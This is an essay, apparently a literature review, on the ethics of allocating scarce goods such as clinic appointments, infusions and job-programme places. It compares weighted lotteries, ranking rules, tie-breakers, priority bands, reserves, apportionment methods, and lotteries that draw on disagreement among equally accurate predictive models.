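In all these cases each person belongs to only one group. In a footnote, Taurek mentions but sets aside a harder case in which one option would help A, another would help A and B, and a third would help only C. *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (Vong 2020) calls such cases overlap cases and argues that because of them, anyone who favours lotteries must accept weights, since equal chances can be impossible or implausible. In one example, a good can go to A and B, to A and C, to D and E, or to D and F. A wins whenever B or C does, so if everyone has some chance, A's must be larger than B's or C's. Vong would give each pair one chance in four, which makes A and D twice as likely to win as the others.

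His general method is more complicated. Suppose a specialist can add one session to the week. Eli, Fay and Gus could come in the morning, Gus and Hope could come in the afternoon, and all four have equal claims. Each starts with a weight of one quarter. Eli and Fay can come only in the morning, so all their weight goes to that session, and all of Hope's goes to the afternoon. Vong divides Gus's weight according to how many other patients in each session have chances that depend on where it goes. There are two in the morning and one in the afternoon, so two thirds of his quarter goes to the morning and one third to the afternoon. The morning's chance of being chosen is its total weight, 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6, or two thirds, and the afternoon's is one third. Gus is therefore certain of a visit, Eli and Fay each have a 67% chance, and Hope has a 33% chance.

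Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, uses a case with this structure to identify a flaw in Vong's method. Suppose the booking system also lists two smaller morning sessions, one for Eli and Fay and the other for Fay and Gus. Nobody would choose either, since the full morning session serves the same people and one more, so Vong's method ends by transferring the smaller sessions' chances to the full one. But listing them has already changed how the patients' weights divide. The morning's chance rises from 66.7% to 68.75%, and Hope's falls from 33.3% to 31.25%, because of two options the clinic will never use. Hausman notes that deleting such options beforehand prevents this change but doesn't explain why they should have affected the result. Timmermann's draw doesn't have this problem. If it picks Gus first, it draws again among the three patients who could be seen with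 him, so the morning's chance is 66.7% however the system lists the sessions.

Vong objects to Timmermann's draw with an example of 1,000 people, in which a rescuer can save the first 500, the last 500 or any two people. Timmermann's method saves a group of 500 slightly less than half the time and otherwise saves only two people. Vong finds this deeply implausible, and his own method saves 500 people two times in three. When Tank and colleagues replace the pairs with groups of three, the chance that Vong's lottery saves 500 people drops to 25%. They also show that no method can always favour larger groups if it gives every claimant equal influence. Suppose a rescuer can save any three of four people, or a separate pair. The pair has two of the six claims, so it gets a one-third chance, while each of the four possible trios gets only one sixth.

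Tank and colleagues conclude that some lotteries serve large numbers better than others, but that there is no minimum every lottery must meet. Their measure is the average number of people saved, divided by the largest number that could be saved at once. On the 1,000-person case with pairs, Vong's lottery scores 0.67 and Timmermann's 0.50. With groups of three, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.2541 and 0.2538. They found no case in which Timmermann's does better. For a booking system, the advantage of Vong's lottery has to be weighed against the fact that its result can depend on how someone typed in the options.

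Hausman doubts that any single formula can settle how to weigh the number of people served against equal chances. He uses another of Vong's examples, in which a good can go to persons 1 to 500, to persons 501 to 1,000, or to persons 2 to 999. Vong's lottery gives the group of 998 about a 96% chance and leaves persons 1 and 1,000 with 2% each. Tossing a coin between the two groups of 500 would give everyone an even chance but serve far fewer people. If the good is a life-saving medicine, Hausman would give it to the 998 without a lottery. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, he thinks equal chances may matter more. If he is right, an agent that allocates goods would need separate instructions for different kinds of goods.

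### Earlier winners and losers

Waiting lists can change after a draw but before anyone receives the good. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case of Vong's in which sailors A and B fall overboard from a ship with one buoy. B wins a draw for the buoy, but before the captain throws it, C and D fall in too. Le Blevennec compares three ways of holding a second draw.

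| Second draw | Chances in the second draw | Overall chances across both draws |
|---|---|---|
| A is out and the rest are equal | B, C and D 1/3 each | A and B 1/6 each, C and D 1/3 each |
| Everyone starts again | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| A is out and B takes over A's chance | B 1/2, C and D 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

Vong attributes the first procedure to Broome and objects that it doubles sailors' chances of rescue because they fell in late. He prefers to start the draw again. He thinks a fair draw satisfies A's claim to a fair procedure but not A's claim to be rescued, and that the first draw is no longer fair once C and D arrive. Broome replied that this ignores B's win. If new sailors kept falling in, B could win draw after draw and still drown after losing the last one. Broome suggested the third procedure instead, and Le Blevennec defends it.

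Vong answered that winning a draw gives nobody a special claim. Suppose B wins a defective buoy, which will save him but cause him great stress, and the captain then finds a sound one. If the captain throws the sound buoy to B and the defective one to A, it would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he won. Le Blevennec reverses the case. If B wins the sound buoy and the captain throws him the defective one, B does seem to have a complaint, even though he survives. In Vong's version, B may also have a complaint, but no reason to press it. This commits Le Blevennec to the odd view, which she accepts, that someone who wins a red buoy has a claim to that particular buoy even when a blue one is just as good.

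Each person's overall chance is the same under the last two procedures, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A clinic has a practical reason not to discard the first result entirely, because if every new arrival cancelled the draw, anyone who disliked a result could cancel it by adding a name to the list.

The third procedure also works with unequal claims. Suppose Ben wins the draw against Ana and Cy, and a fourth patient with a score of 5 joins the list before the clinic confirms his appointment. Ben enters the second draw with all ten original tickets, and the newcomer enters with five. Across both draws, Ana's chance was 33%, Ben's 20%, Cy's 13% and the newcomer's 33%, the same as if all four had been on the list from the start.

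Le Blevennec would exclude losers only from further draws for the same benefit. Next week's slot is a different benefit, so Ana and Cy can enter again. Neither she nor Vong proposes extra tickets for people who have lost before, but a clinic could provide them by counting waiting time towards the strength of a claim. Without extra tickets, and if a patient with a similar score replaced each week's winner, Cy would have a 20% chance of winning each week and a 41% chance of still being on the list after four draws.

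## The case for ranking first and drawing only among equals

Piller would hold a draw whenever claims are close, but a stricter view allows one only when they are equal. The clinic decides in advance which reasons count, such as urgency and time spent waiting, and includes them all in the score. Ana's 5 and Ben's 3 then reflect everything that counts in favour of either of them, so the clinic has no further reason to give Ben a chance.

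### Keeping bad reasons out

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone (2010) examines three common defences of drawing lots: that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice, that a draw is fair, and that it changes people's incentives. He argues that all three depend on what he calls the sanitizing effect, meaning that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision by using no reasons at all.

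If a receptionist has to choose between Ana and Ben when both score 5, she might favour the one who was more polite on the phone, or whose surname sounds familiar, without noticing. Manners and surnames can't affect a coin toss, but neither can medical need, so a clinic that tossed a coin when the scores were 5 and 3 would ignore the reason it most wants to act on. In a later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones. In a tie no good reason is at stake, so even a slight risk of bias is enough to justify drawing lots.

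Stone also sets three conditions for a just lottery. The allocator must treat like claims alike, satisfy claims in order of strength when it can't satisfy them all, and never withhold a good that would help one person without making anyone else worse off. Together these form a ranking rule with a lottery to break ties. The reviewer objects to the third condition, agreeing with Broome that wasting a good can be fair.

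Stone's argument supports drawing lots in ties better than it supports restricting draws to ties. If the clinic suspects that its scores reflect prejudice, the scores are partly bad reasons themselves, and his own test could favour a draw between patients who score 5 and 3. Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that a sexist doctor will score Ana lower than Ben from the start, even if they are equally needy, so the draw will never take place. Henning concludes that an allocator who can't trust people to choose between equals can't trust them to identify equals either, and would have to draw lots for everything. If the allocator does trust them, they can choose without a draw.

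This is too simple for a clinic. Staff who score patients against written criteria leave a record that someone else can check, but a person who simply picks one of two equals does not. Henning expects this kind of reply and thinks it naive, since racists have misjudged supposedly objective qualities for centuries. Written criteria still make bias easier to find, though they don't prevent it.

His other objection is stronger. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin that everyone believes is fair, Ben loses, and an expert then discovers that the coin nearly always lands on Ana's side. The decision wasn't based on a bad reason, so on Stone's account Ben has no complaint, yet many people who favour lotteries would say he has one. The sanitizing effect explains why the clinic shouldn't let the receptionist break ties, but not why the coin has to be fair.

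### What should break a tie

Many triage guidelines use an extra reason to break ties. Jølstad and Gustavsson, in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, cite a survey of 26 guidelines from American states, about half of which included tiebreakers. Guidelines and ethicists have suggested age, work in health care, order of arrival and lotteries as tiebreakers. Jølstad and Gustavsson call the reasons that determine the ranking primary considerations, and those that count only in a tie secondary considerations. In one proposal they discuss, need and waiting time decide who gets a donor liver, and personal responsibility for the illness is used only to break ties.

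Their first objection is that a reason that matters in a tie should matter elsewhere too. Suppose the clinic uses youth as a tiebreaker and Ben is younger than Ana. If both score 5, Ben is certain to get the slot, but if Ana scores 5.1, his age counts for nothing. Guideline writers tend to make age a tiebreaker because it is controversial and they want to give it very little weight, but in a tie it alone decides who gets the slot. A clinic that thinks youth matters slightly can add a small amount to Ben's score instead.

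Their second objection is that a reason too minor to enter the ranking is unlikely to outweigh the case for a lottery, which is strongest when nothing else separates the claimants. Claimants can also tie on secondary considerations, and the clinic would then need a third reason, and perhaps a fourth, each less important than the last. Jølstad and Gustavsson would therefore put everything that matters into the ranking and settle ties by lottery, though they concede that people dislike lotteries and that tossing a coin to choose between patients could distress clinicians.

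This is a convincing argument against secondary considerations, but a follower of Broome can use the first objection against the tie-break lottery itself. If giving Ben a fair chance matters when he scores 5, it should still matter when he scores 4.9. Supporters of the middle position could answer that a draw gives claimants nothing of value and only protects the decision from bias, so at 4.9 the clinic has nothing to weigh against Ana's stronger claim. Or they could accept that chances have value and argue that outcomes always take priority.

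### Does a chance give the loser anything?

Broome's idea of surrogate satisfaction implies that a chance gives the loser something. Henning argues against this by comparing a chance to a can opener. Several hungry people want the only can of food. One procedure gives everyone an opener and then gives one person the can, while another gives the winner both together. Under the first procedure, it makes sense to take an opener because the can would be useless without one. But having an opener doesn't make anyone who goes hungry better off, and nobody has a reason to prefer the first procedure.

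In another of Henning's examples, a rescuer can save A or B and will either toss a coin or save whoever's name is already on a piece of paper. B thinks the paper is equally likely to carry either name, and so has no reason to prefer the toss. If B thought the paper slightly more likely to carry B's name, B should prefer the paper. Henning calls it double counting to value a chance in addition to the prospect of rescue. If a chance had that extra value, B might sensibly accept worse odds of survival to have one.

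Stone objects to treating chances as compensation for not getting a kidney, and his reviewer finds the objection persuasive. If chances were compensation, the losers should receive a greater chance than the winner, but no allocator can give one patient the kidney and the others a better chance of it.

These arguments succeed against the view that a chance is a benefit, but not against the weaker premise Piller finds in Broome, which is only about how fairly an allocator gives out chances. The biased coin case supports that premise, because Ben has a complaint about the bias even though losing a fair toss would have left him just as ill.

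Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that a chance satisfies a claim to some extent but thinks Broome gives it too much weight. He holds that fairness in chances is "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcomes, so it counts only between options whose outcomes are equally fair. In his main example, as Wintein and Heilmann set it out, Dillon has a claim of strength 6, Emma has a claim of strength 4, and the good is worth 100. Lazenby thinks it fairest to give Dillon 60 and Emma 40, followed in order by destroying the good, giving it all to Dillon, holding a weighted lottery, tossing a coin, and giving it all to Emma.

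Giving Dillon everything ranks ahead of the lotteries because it comes closest to his fair share. If he gets everything, he has 40 more than his share, and if Emma gets everything, he has 60 less. A weighted lottery therefore misses his share by 48 on average and a coin toss by 50. But the same reasoning applies when the claims are 51 and 49. Giving the stronger claimant everything then misses by 49, and a weighted lottery misses by 49.98 on average. Lazenby would take away the weaker claimant's 49% chance to reduce the average miss by about 2%.

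That is hard to accept without a reason why chances should never outweigh outcomes. Wintein and Heilmann point to parliamentary seats, gold medals and competitive bids, where the stronger claim wins however small the margin. These examples are weaker support than they seem. The claim to a medal comes from the rules of the race, which give all of it to whoever finishes first, but no such rule gives a slightly sicker patient the whole claim to an appointment.

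Lazenby's argument against Stone is better. Suppose an allocator hands out chances one at a time, and Ana has already had one and lost. Other things being equal, it seems right to give the next chance to Ben. Someone who thinks that a losing chance gives a person nothing can't easily explain this. But the example works only if other things are equal, because a clinic that counts waiting time would treat Ana's loss as a reason to favour her.

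In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann asks what an allocator can truthfully tell the loser. After a coin toss, the clinic can tell Ben that he could easily have won, because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed the result without changing anything about him. Not every equal lottery passes this test. An allocator might choose between two 50-year-olds by looking up the random numbers that once assigned them to universities. Nobody remembers the numbers, so as far as anyone knows the odds are even. But with a different number, the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person, so telling him that he could easily have won is not much of an answer. By this test, a booking agent should make a new draw for each tie rather than reuse a number that has already shaped a patient's treatment.

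Spiekermann discusses only equal claims, where the clinic has nothing better to tell the loser. When claims differ, the clinic can use the ranking rule and tell Ben that Ana needed the visit more. If it holds a weighted lottery and Cy wins, it can tell Ana that she could easily have won, but she can object that she should have won because her need was greater. His account therefore supports a draw between equal claims but not between claims of 5 and 2, and it doesn't depend on surrogate satisfaction. It is less helpful when the claims are 5 and 4.9, because "she needed it more" may be true but is a weak reason for giving Ben no chance.

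### How wide a tie should be

How often the clinic draws lots depends on what it counts as a tie. Jølstad and Gustavsson note that with a precise measure, such as years of good health, two patients will nearly always differ slightly. Ties are more common under a set of Australian pandemic guidelines, which sort patients into just two groups, high and low priority, by how likely they are to recover and benefit from treatment. Each group is a priority band, a range of scores that the allocator treats as equal.

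Suppose ten patients want one slot, and their scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The clinic draws lots within the highest band.

| Rule | Chance at a score of 10 | Chance at 6 | Chance at 5 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One band | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Two bands of five patients | 20% | 20% | 0% | 8 |
| Five bands of two patients | 50% | 0% | 0% | 9.5 |
| Ten bands of one patient | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
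| Weighted lottery | 18.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 7 |

With one wide band, the rule is an equal lottery, and with ten narrow bands, it is a ranking rule. With two bands, the patients who score 6 and 5 fall in different bands, so the first has a 20% chance and the second has none, although they differ by one point. The patients who score 10 and 6 have the same chance, although they differ by four points. In a weighted lottery, the chances of the patients who score 6 and 5 would differ by less than two percentage points.

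Narrower bands move the sharp drop in patients' chances but don't remove it. With five bands, the chance falls from 50% for the patient who scores 9 to zero for the patient who scores 8. More slots can make the drop smaller. If the clinic had seven slots and two bands, the top five patients would each get a visit and the other five would draw for the remaining two, so the patient who scores 6 would be certain of a visit and the patient who scores 5 would have a 40% chance.

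The clinic can't avoid sharp cutoffs between bands by treating any two patients within a point of each other as tied. Under that rule, 10 ties with 9, 9 with 8, and so on down to 1, though nobody thinks 10 ties with 1. So whoever sets the bands has to defend their width, either by arguing that differences inside a band don't matter or by admitting that the clinic can't measure them. The first defence is plausible for a gap of one point but not for the gap between 10 and 6.

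Wide bands could also let reasons that were too minor for the ranking decide a large share of cases, because so many patients are tied. The Australian guidelines, for example, suggest past disadvantage and work as a health professional as possible tiebreakers within the high-priority group.

### Reserves

An allocator that wants to help a group, such as people from deprived neighbourhoods, can use a reserve instead of deciding how many points each member's disadvantage is worth. The score stays the same, and the allocator doesn't have to fit every aim into a single ranking. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes reserves as a well-established way to reach compromises between groups with competing aims.

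Massachusetts adopted a reserve for monoclonal antibodies, a Covid-19 treatment given by infusion to outpatients. The state's guidance, which *Breaking Barriers* quotes, put people aged 65 or over and adults with a body mass index of at least 35 ahead of other eligible patients. If there were still too many patients, hospitals were to hold a lottery "with 20% of units set aside for vulnerable populations".

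*A Novel Approach to Equitable Distribution of Scarce Therapeutics* (Rubin, Dryden-Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Mass General Brigham health system ran the scheme. It filled the open 80% of appointments first, in order of lottery number, and vulnerable patients could win these too. It then offered the reserved 20% to those who had missed out, first to people from the most deprived postcode areas and then to people from towns with many infections. Any appointments they did not fill went to the next patients on the general list.

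The state chose a 20% reserve so that people from the more vulnerable half of neighbourhoods, as ranked by a federal index, would get about 60% of appointments, matching their share of the state's cases. If they made up half of the patients in the lottery, they would win half of the unreserved appointments, or 40% of the total, and the reserve would raise their share to 60%.

The order in which a hospital fills reserved and open places matters as much as the size of the reserve. Suppose 200 patients, half of them vulnerable, compete for 100 infusions, 20 of which are reserved for vulnerable patients. If the hospital fills the open places first, vulnerable patients can expect 60 infusions and the others 40. If it fills the reserve first, using the same lottery numbers, the 20 vulnerable patients with the best numbers take the reserved places, but most of them would have won open places anyway.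 Vulnerable patients then win only about 30 of the 80 open places, which brings their total to 50, the same number they could expect with no reserve.

Patients from the most vulnerable quarter of areas received 27.0% of the offers. Rubin and colleagues calculate that they would have received 19.8% in a lottery without a reserve. These patients also made up 25.3% of those who had an infusion (46 people), compared with a calculated 17.6% (32 people) without the reserve. The calculation assumes that nothing else would have changed.

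The reserve affected who received an offer more than who could use it. Staff called 480 patients, of whom 132 declined, 61 didn't answer and 191 had the infusion. Patients from the most vulnerable areas made up nearly a third of those who declined. The health system at first entered eligible patients automatically, so that those with good access to a doctor would have no advantage. It later required a doctor's referral, which wasted fewer calls but risked restoring that advantage.

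A reserve avoids the first objection to tiebreakers, because group membership affects a fixed share of the goods whether or not anyone ties. But eligibility still has a cutoff, so a well-off patient in a deprived postcode area could qualify for the Massachusetts reserve while a poor patient a street away might not.

### Sharing out several goods without a draw

When each person can use several units of a good, an allocator can divide the units roughly in proportion to people's claims and seldom needs a draw. Wintein and Heilmann propose doing this with apportionment methods, which legislatures use to assign whole numbers of seats according to population.

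The obvious method is to calculate everyone's proportional share, hand out the whole units, and give whatever is left to the people with the largest fractions. Wintein and Heilmann think this fits Lazenby's view, but they show that it can leave someone with less because there is more to distribute. In one of their examples, a will leaves six horses to Alice, six to Bob and one to Charlie, but thieves take eight of the thirteen. The shares of the remaining five are 2.31, 2.31 and 0.38, so Alice and Bob get two horses each and Charlie gets one. If one stolen horse is then recovered, the shares rise to 2.77, 2.77 and 0.46, so Alice and Bob get three each and Charlie gets none.

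Webster's method, which Wintein and Heilmann prefer, avoids this. The allocator divides every claim by the same number, rounds each result to the nearest whole number, and adjusts the divisor until the total matches the supply. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy, with claims of 5, 3 and 2, all want as many physiotherapy sessions as they can get, and the clinic has four. Dividing by 2.5 gives 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so Ana gets two sessions and the others get one each.

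| Sessions available | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under Webster's method, adding a session never leaves anyone with fewer. If the clinic found a fifth session, Ana and Ben would tie for it, and the method would break the tie with an equal draw. It never calls for a weighted lottery. A single dose of medicine would go to the person who would otherwise die, not the person who would otherwise lose a finger.

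The method does little for Cy when the good is a specialist appointment that each patient needs only once. Ana leaves the list after her visit, and if new patients with higher scores keep arriving, Cy may never be seen. The clinic could still use the method for groups. It could divide forty appointments a month among referring practices in proportion to their patients' needs, then rank the patients within each practice.

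## Can the strength of a claim be measured well enough?

Webster's method and the weighted lottery both need numbers for the strengths of claims, such as 5, 3 and 2, and a clinic may have no good way to get them. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, argue that fairness therefore can't require weighted lotteries. They take Hooker's case of the medicine that could save one person's life or another's finger, and add a version in which the second person would lose an arm. Someone who may lose an arm should have a better chance against the dying patient than someone who may lose a finger. But how much better depends on how much worse it is to lose an arm, and they see no accurate way to calculate that. In their view, a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair, and fairness can't require something nearly impossible.

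Some claims are easier to measure. Piller says the weights are obvious if one person has put nine hours into a shared task and another has put in one. He notes that some people would use expected utility theory for harder cases. If someone is indifferent between losing a finger for certain and a 2% risk of losing an arm, the theory implies that losing the arm is 50 times as bad for that person as losing the finger. The clinic would still have to compare one person's losses with another's, which Broome thinks is possible but many others doubt.

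Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that a lottery needs only the relative strengths of claims. Two patients who will both die without the medicine have equal claims, whatever number anyone attaches to a life. His main point is that a theory of fairness differs from a method of measurement. To revise their beliefs in light of evidence using Bayes's rule, people need to know exactly how confident they were beforehand, and hardly anyone does. They use approximations and don't conclude that the rule is wrong. Sharadin thinks they can treat Broome's theory the same way.

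This protects the theory, but a booking agent still needs numbers. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh 2025) suggests that the weights can be imprecise. Suppose the clinic will say only that Ana's claim is between 1.5 and 2.5 times as strong as Ben's. In a draw between them, any chance for Ana from 60% to 71% fits that judgement. The agent has to pick one figure, but the clinic needn't claim that it is the only right one.

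### Do ranking rules escape the objection?

A ranking rule needs only the order of the claims, so it seems to avoid the problem of measuring their strength. Sharadin denies this, arguing that any theory of fairness must also cover divisible goods and that nobody thinks the stronger claimant should get all of those. This is a reasonable point about theories of fairness, but a clinic that hands out only appointments can ignore it because appointments are indivisible.

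The clinic has a more practical difficulty if its score combines different kinds of claim. Suppose it adds half a point for each month of waiting to a score for urgency. Ana has 4.5 points for urgency and has waited one month, Ben has 1.5 points and has waited three months, and Cy has 1 point and has waited two months. Their totals are 5, 3 and 2. If each month were worth two points, the totals would be 6.5, 7.5 and 5, and Ben would come first. The order depends on how the clinic weighs urgency against waiting, which is as hard to settle as how to weigh arms against fingers.

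Ben overtakes Ana in the ranking when a month is worth more than 1.5 points. Raising the value from 1.4 to 1.6 therefore moves the slot from Ana to Ben under the ranking rule, but only raises Ben's chance from 37% to 38% in the weighted lottery. The lottery needs more measurement but is less sensitive to small measurement errors.

Weighted lotteries have a measurement problem that rankings avoid. If the clinic added 5 points to everyone's score, the order would stay the same, but the chances would change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 32% and 28%. Scores work as weights only if zero means no claim at all, which isn't true of many scales. The FICO credit score, for example, runs from 300 to 850, so an applicant with 800 doesn't have twice the claim of one with 400. An agent that used such scores directly as lottery weights would produce meaningless chances.

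### Two weaker conditions

Jain and colleagues answer Kirkpatrick and Eastwood by pointing out that every basis for allocation, including total benefit, faces the same difficulty. They also ask for less than exact proportion. Their definition of a fair allocation has two conditions:

- People with stronger claims have better chances.
- Stronger claims don't completely override weaker ones, so everyone with a claim has some chance.

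A ranking rule fails both conditions, since it gives Ben and Cy the same zero chance even though Ben's claim is stronger. An equal lottery fails the first. Lotteries with chances proportional to the scores or to their squares meet both. To meet the conditions, an agent has to know who has a claim and how the claims rank, but not how many times stronger one claim is than another.

This largely answers the objection, but it gives the agent very little guidance. If Ana's claim is stronger than Ben's and Ben's is stronger than Cy's, the conditions allow Ana any chance above one third and below 100%. Near the top of that range, the lottery would almost always pick Ana, as a ranking rule would.

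Jain and colleagues also think it unfair to commit firmly to an uncertain estimate of someone's claim, as a ranking rule does. Allocators often estimate claims with software trained on past cases. The estimate can be wrong because someone chose a poor target for the software to predict, recorded the wrong facts or had data on few similar people. In one widely used census data set, 95% of people have recorded characteristics that fit both high and low earners.

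They accept Hooker's point that a full weighted lottery can go too far when claims are very unequal, so they propose a partial lottery. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 places. The allocator gives 25 places to the top 25 applicants and allocates the other 25 by weighted lottery among the next 50. In simulations with several distributions of claims, this kind of lottery reduced expected benefit by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

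The partial lottery still has cutoffs, but they are less severe than a ranking rule's. The person ranked 25th is certain of a place, the person ranked 26th has about an even chance, and the person ranked 76th has no chance.

Research funders already use similar rules. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and that funders such as the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have followed. Most give every proposal above a minimum standard an equal chance, so a clearly better proposal can lose to a clearly worse one. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates each proposal's quality and a range of plausible values. If it has money for *k* grants, it funds proposals whose whole range is above the *k*-th highest estimate, rejects those whose whole range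 is below it, and holds an equal draw among the rest for the remaining grants.

Goldberg and colleagues show that this method can lower some people's chances when the budget grows. Suppose a clinic used it to fill one slot. Ana's estimated score is 5, with a range of 3 to 7, and Ben's is 4, with a range of 3 to 5.5. Three other patients score 3, with ranges of 2 to 4.5. The line is at 5, which only Ana's and Ben's ranges include, so each has a 50% chance. If the clinic then finds a second slot, the line drops to 4, which all five ranges include, so Ana's and Ben's chances fall to 40%, the same as everyone else's.

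### Letting equally accurate models vote

The Swiss ranges come from disagreement among reviewers. Software can disagree with itself in much the same way, because two models trained on different samples of the same records may be equally accurate overall but rank individuals differently. Jain and colleagues use this disagreement to decide who enters the draw. They retrain a model 11 times, each time on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions place among the winners gets a place outright. The others enter a lottery weighted by the share of versions that place them among the winners. (The appendix gives slightly different instructions, in which the lottery uses people's scores as weights.)

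Suppose a clinic has two slots and four patients. All 11 models put Ana in the top two, six put Ben there, four Cy and one Dev. Ana gets a slot. The other three enter a lottery for the second slot, in which Ben has a 6/11 chance (55%), Cy 4/11 (36%) and Dev 1/11 (9%).

In this example, the clinic could get the same chances by picking one of the 11 models at random and following its recommendation. A clinic that trains only one model has in effect done this already, since chance determined whether that model favoured Ben, Cy or Dev. But it made that draw only once, without telling anyone, and the result applies to every later patient with the same kind of record. With the vote, the clinic is open about the role of chance and draws again for each slot.

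The votes don't measure the strength of claims, though. Cy's four votes might mean that his need is moderate, or that his record is too thin for the models to agree. A patient with a modest but real claim has no chance if no model puts them in the top two, which breaks the second of Jain and colleagues' conditions. The models can also all be wrong about the same person, since they learn from the same records. Jain and colleagues found people whom every version scored very high or very low, but whose outcomes were the opposite of what the scores predicted.

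The 11 models are also only a sample of the Rashomon set, the full set of models with nearly equal accuracy. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes this theoretical set from the models that researchers manage to train. Another model in the set might select a patient whom none of the 11 selected.

Researchers disagree about whether picking one model from the set is arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* argues that it isn't, following Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), which counts a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the allocator's purposes, and any accurate model serves those. That seems right as a judgement on the allocator, but it doesn't help Cy, who can truthfully say that an equally good model would have given him the slot.

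### The test on Swiss unemployment data

Jain and colleagues tested their methods on Swiss records from 2003. They imagined allocating places on a programme for job-seekers, where the people who would otherwise stay out of work longest had the strongest claims. The data covered 78,294 people who had received no assistance, 44% of whom remained unemployed for at least a year. They trained models on 80% of these people, tested them on the other 20%, and selected a quarter of that test group. They measured usefulness as the share of selected people who stayed unemployed for at least a year, which would be about 44% if people were picked at random.

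The study used three kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a person, a decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines many trees. The table compares the ranking rule with the lottery based on votes and with a lottery of the same size held around the cutoff.

| Model | Places drawn by lot | Share of people in the draw | Ranking rule | Lottery based on votes | Lottery around the cutoff |
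|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, nearly a third of the places went into a draw among 15% of the people, and usefulness fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In each test of roughly 15,700 people, about 2,350 entered a draw for about 1,260 places, and about eight fewer places went to people who stayed unemployed.

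The loss of usefulness was larger when only a tenth of people could be selected. The decision-tree versions then gave such different results that 97% of the places went into the draw, and usefulness fell from 69.5% to 64.6%. A lottery of the same size around the cutoff reduced it only to 68.3%. Jain and colleagues also tried an equal draw among the 20% of people whose records were least like the training data. It affected no more than 3% of the places and lowered usefulness by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

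The draw sacrifices little benefit with the random forest because the versions mostly disagree about people with similar prospects. This is a good reason to treat a wide group near the cutoff as tied, but someone who favours only tie-break lotteries could accept that. It doesn't show that a lottery would sacrifice little benefit among claims as far apart as 5, 3 and 2.

The records also don't show whether the programmes would have helped. A person who stayed unemployed counts as a useful choice even if training would have made no difference, and a person who found a job after eleven months doesn't count even if training would have put them back to work within six. Someone out of work for five years counts the same as someone out of work for one, so the measure misses much of the harm in passing over a very strong claim. The test also excludes the 22% of people in the full data set who received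 assistance, though caseworkers may have chosen them for their need. Jain and colleagues deliberately equated a person's claim with usefulness to the programme because that is the least favourable assumption for a lottery, but this excludes other grounds for a claim, such as having children to support.

### Being refused everywhere

An error does much more harm when it leads every allocator to refuse the same people, a problem called systemic exclusion. Jain and colleagues trace this concern partly to Creel and Hellman, and report that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies use hiring tools from the same vendor.

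Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all four use the same ranking, the same 25 people get four interviews each and the other 75 get none. If each employer instead picks its 25 in a separate, equal lottery, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. On average, the 100 interviews then go to about 68 people, of whom about 42 get one, 21 get two and 5 get three or four.

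| Rule at all four employers | Refused everywhere |
|---|---|
| Same ranking | 75% |
| Equal draw with shared lottery numbers | 75% |
| Partial lottery, separate draws | 64% |
| Weighted lottery, separate draws | 39% |
| Equal lottery, separate draws | 32% |

The draws must be independent. If the vendor gave each applicant one lottery number and all four employers used it, whoever lost the first draw would lose the rest, and 75% would again get nothing. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the software generated the number from an applicant's email address.

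A weighted lottery reduces exclusion less than an equal one. The table's figure for the weighted lottery assumes that half the applicants have a 40% chance at each employer and the other half have 10%. Of the stronger half, 13% are refused everywhere, compared with 66% of the weaker half. The partial lottery in the table allocates half of each employer's interviews by lot among the quarter of applicants nearest the cutoff, so the 62.5% ranked below them still get no interviews. Drawing fewer places from a wider group of applicants reduces exclusion more. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with slightly noisy scores, the best partial lotteries that gave up 2% of expected benefit reduced exclusion by more than 20% when there were at least three allocators.

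Lotteries are not always the best remedy. If each person needs only one unit of a good, such as a specialist visit, the winners at the first clinic can leave the other lists. Four clinics with identical rankings and 25 slots each would then see all 100 patients, and a shared waiting list would ensure this. Independent draws are most useful when one person can receive several units of a good, such as interviews, and allocators can't or won't coordinate.

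Jain and colleagues add that one refusal can lead to another. Someone who misses an early job has less experience to offer for the next one, so a small initial difference grows. They call this patterned inequality, and argue that using chance in the early rounds can reduce it if winning brings a large enough advantage.

### Vredenburgh's argument against cutoffs

Better software might remove many of these errors, but Vredenburgh objects to cutoffs even when the scores are right. On her reading of Broome, a cutoff is fair only if everyone with a claim gets a chance in proportion to it. This matters more to her argument than the worry that, if a lender requires a credit score of 620, an applicant at 619 may be as creditworthy as one at 621. A university's entry requirements could be a fair cutoff if it admitted students by an equal lottery among everyone who met them, provided that those who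 met them had equal claims and the others had none.

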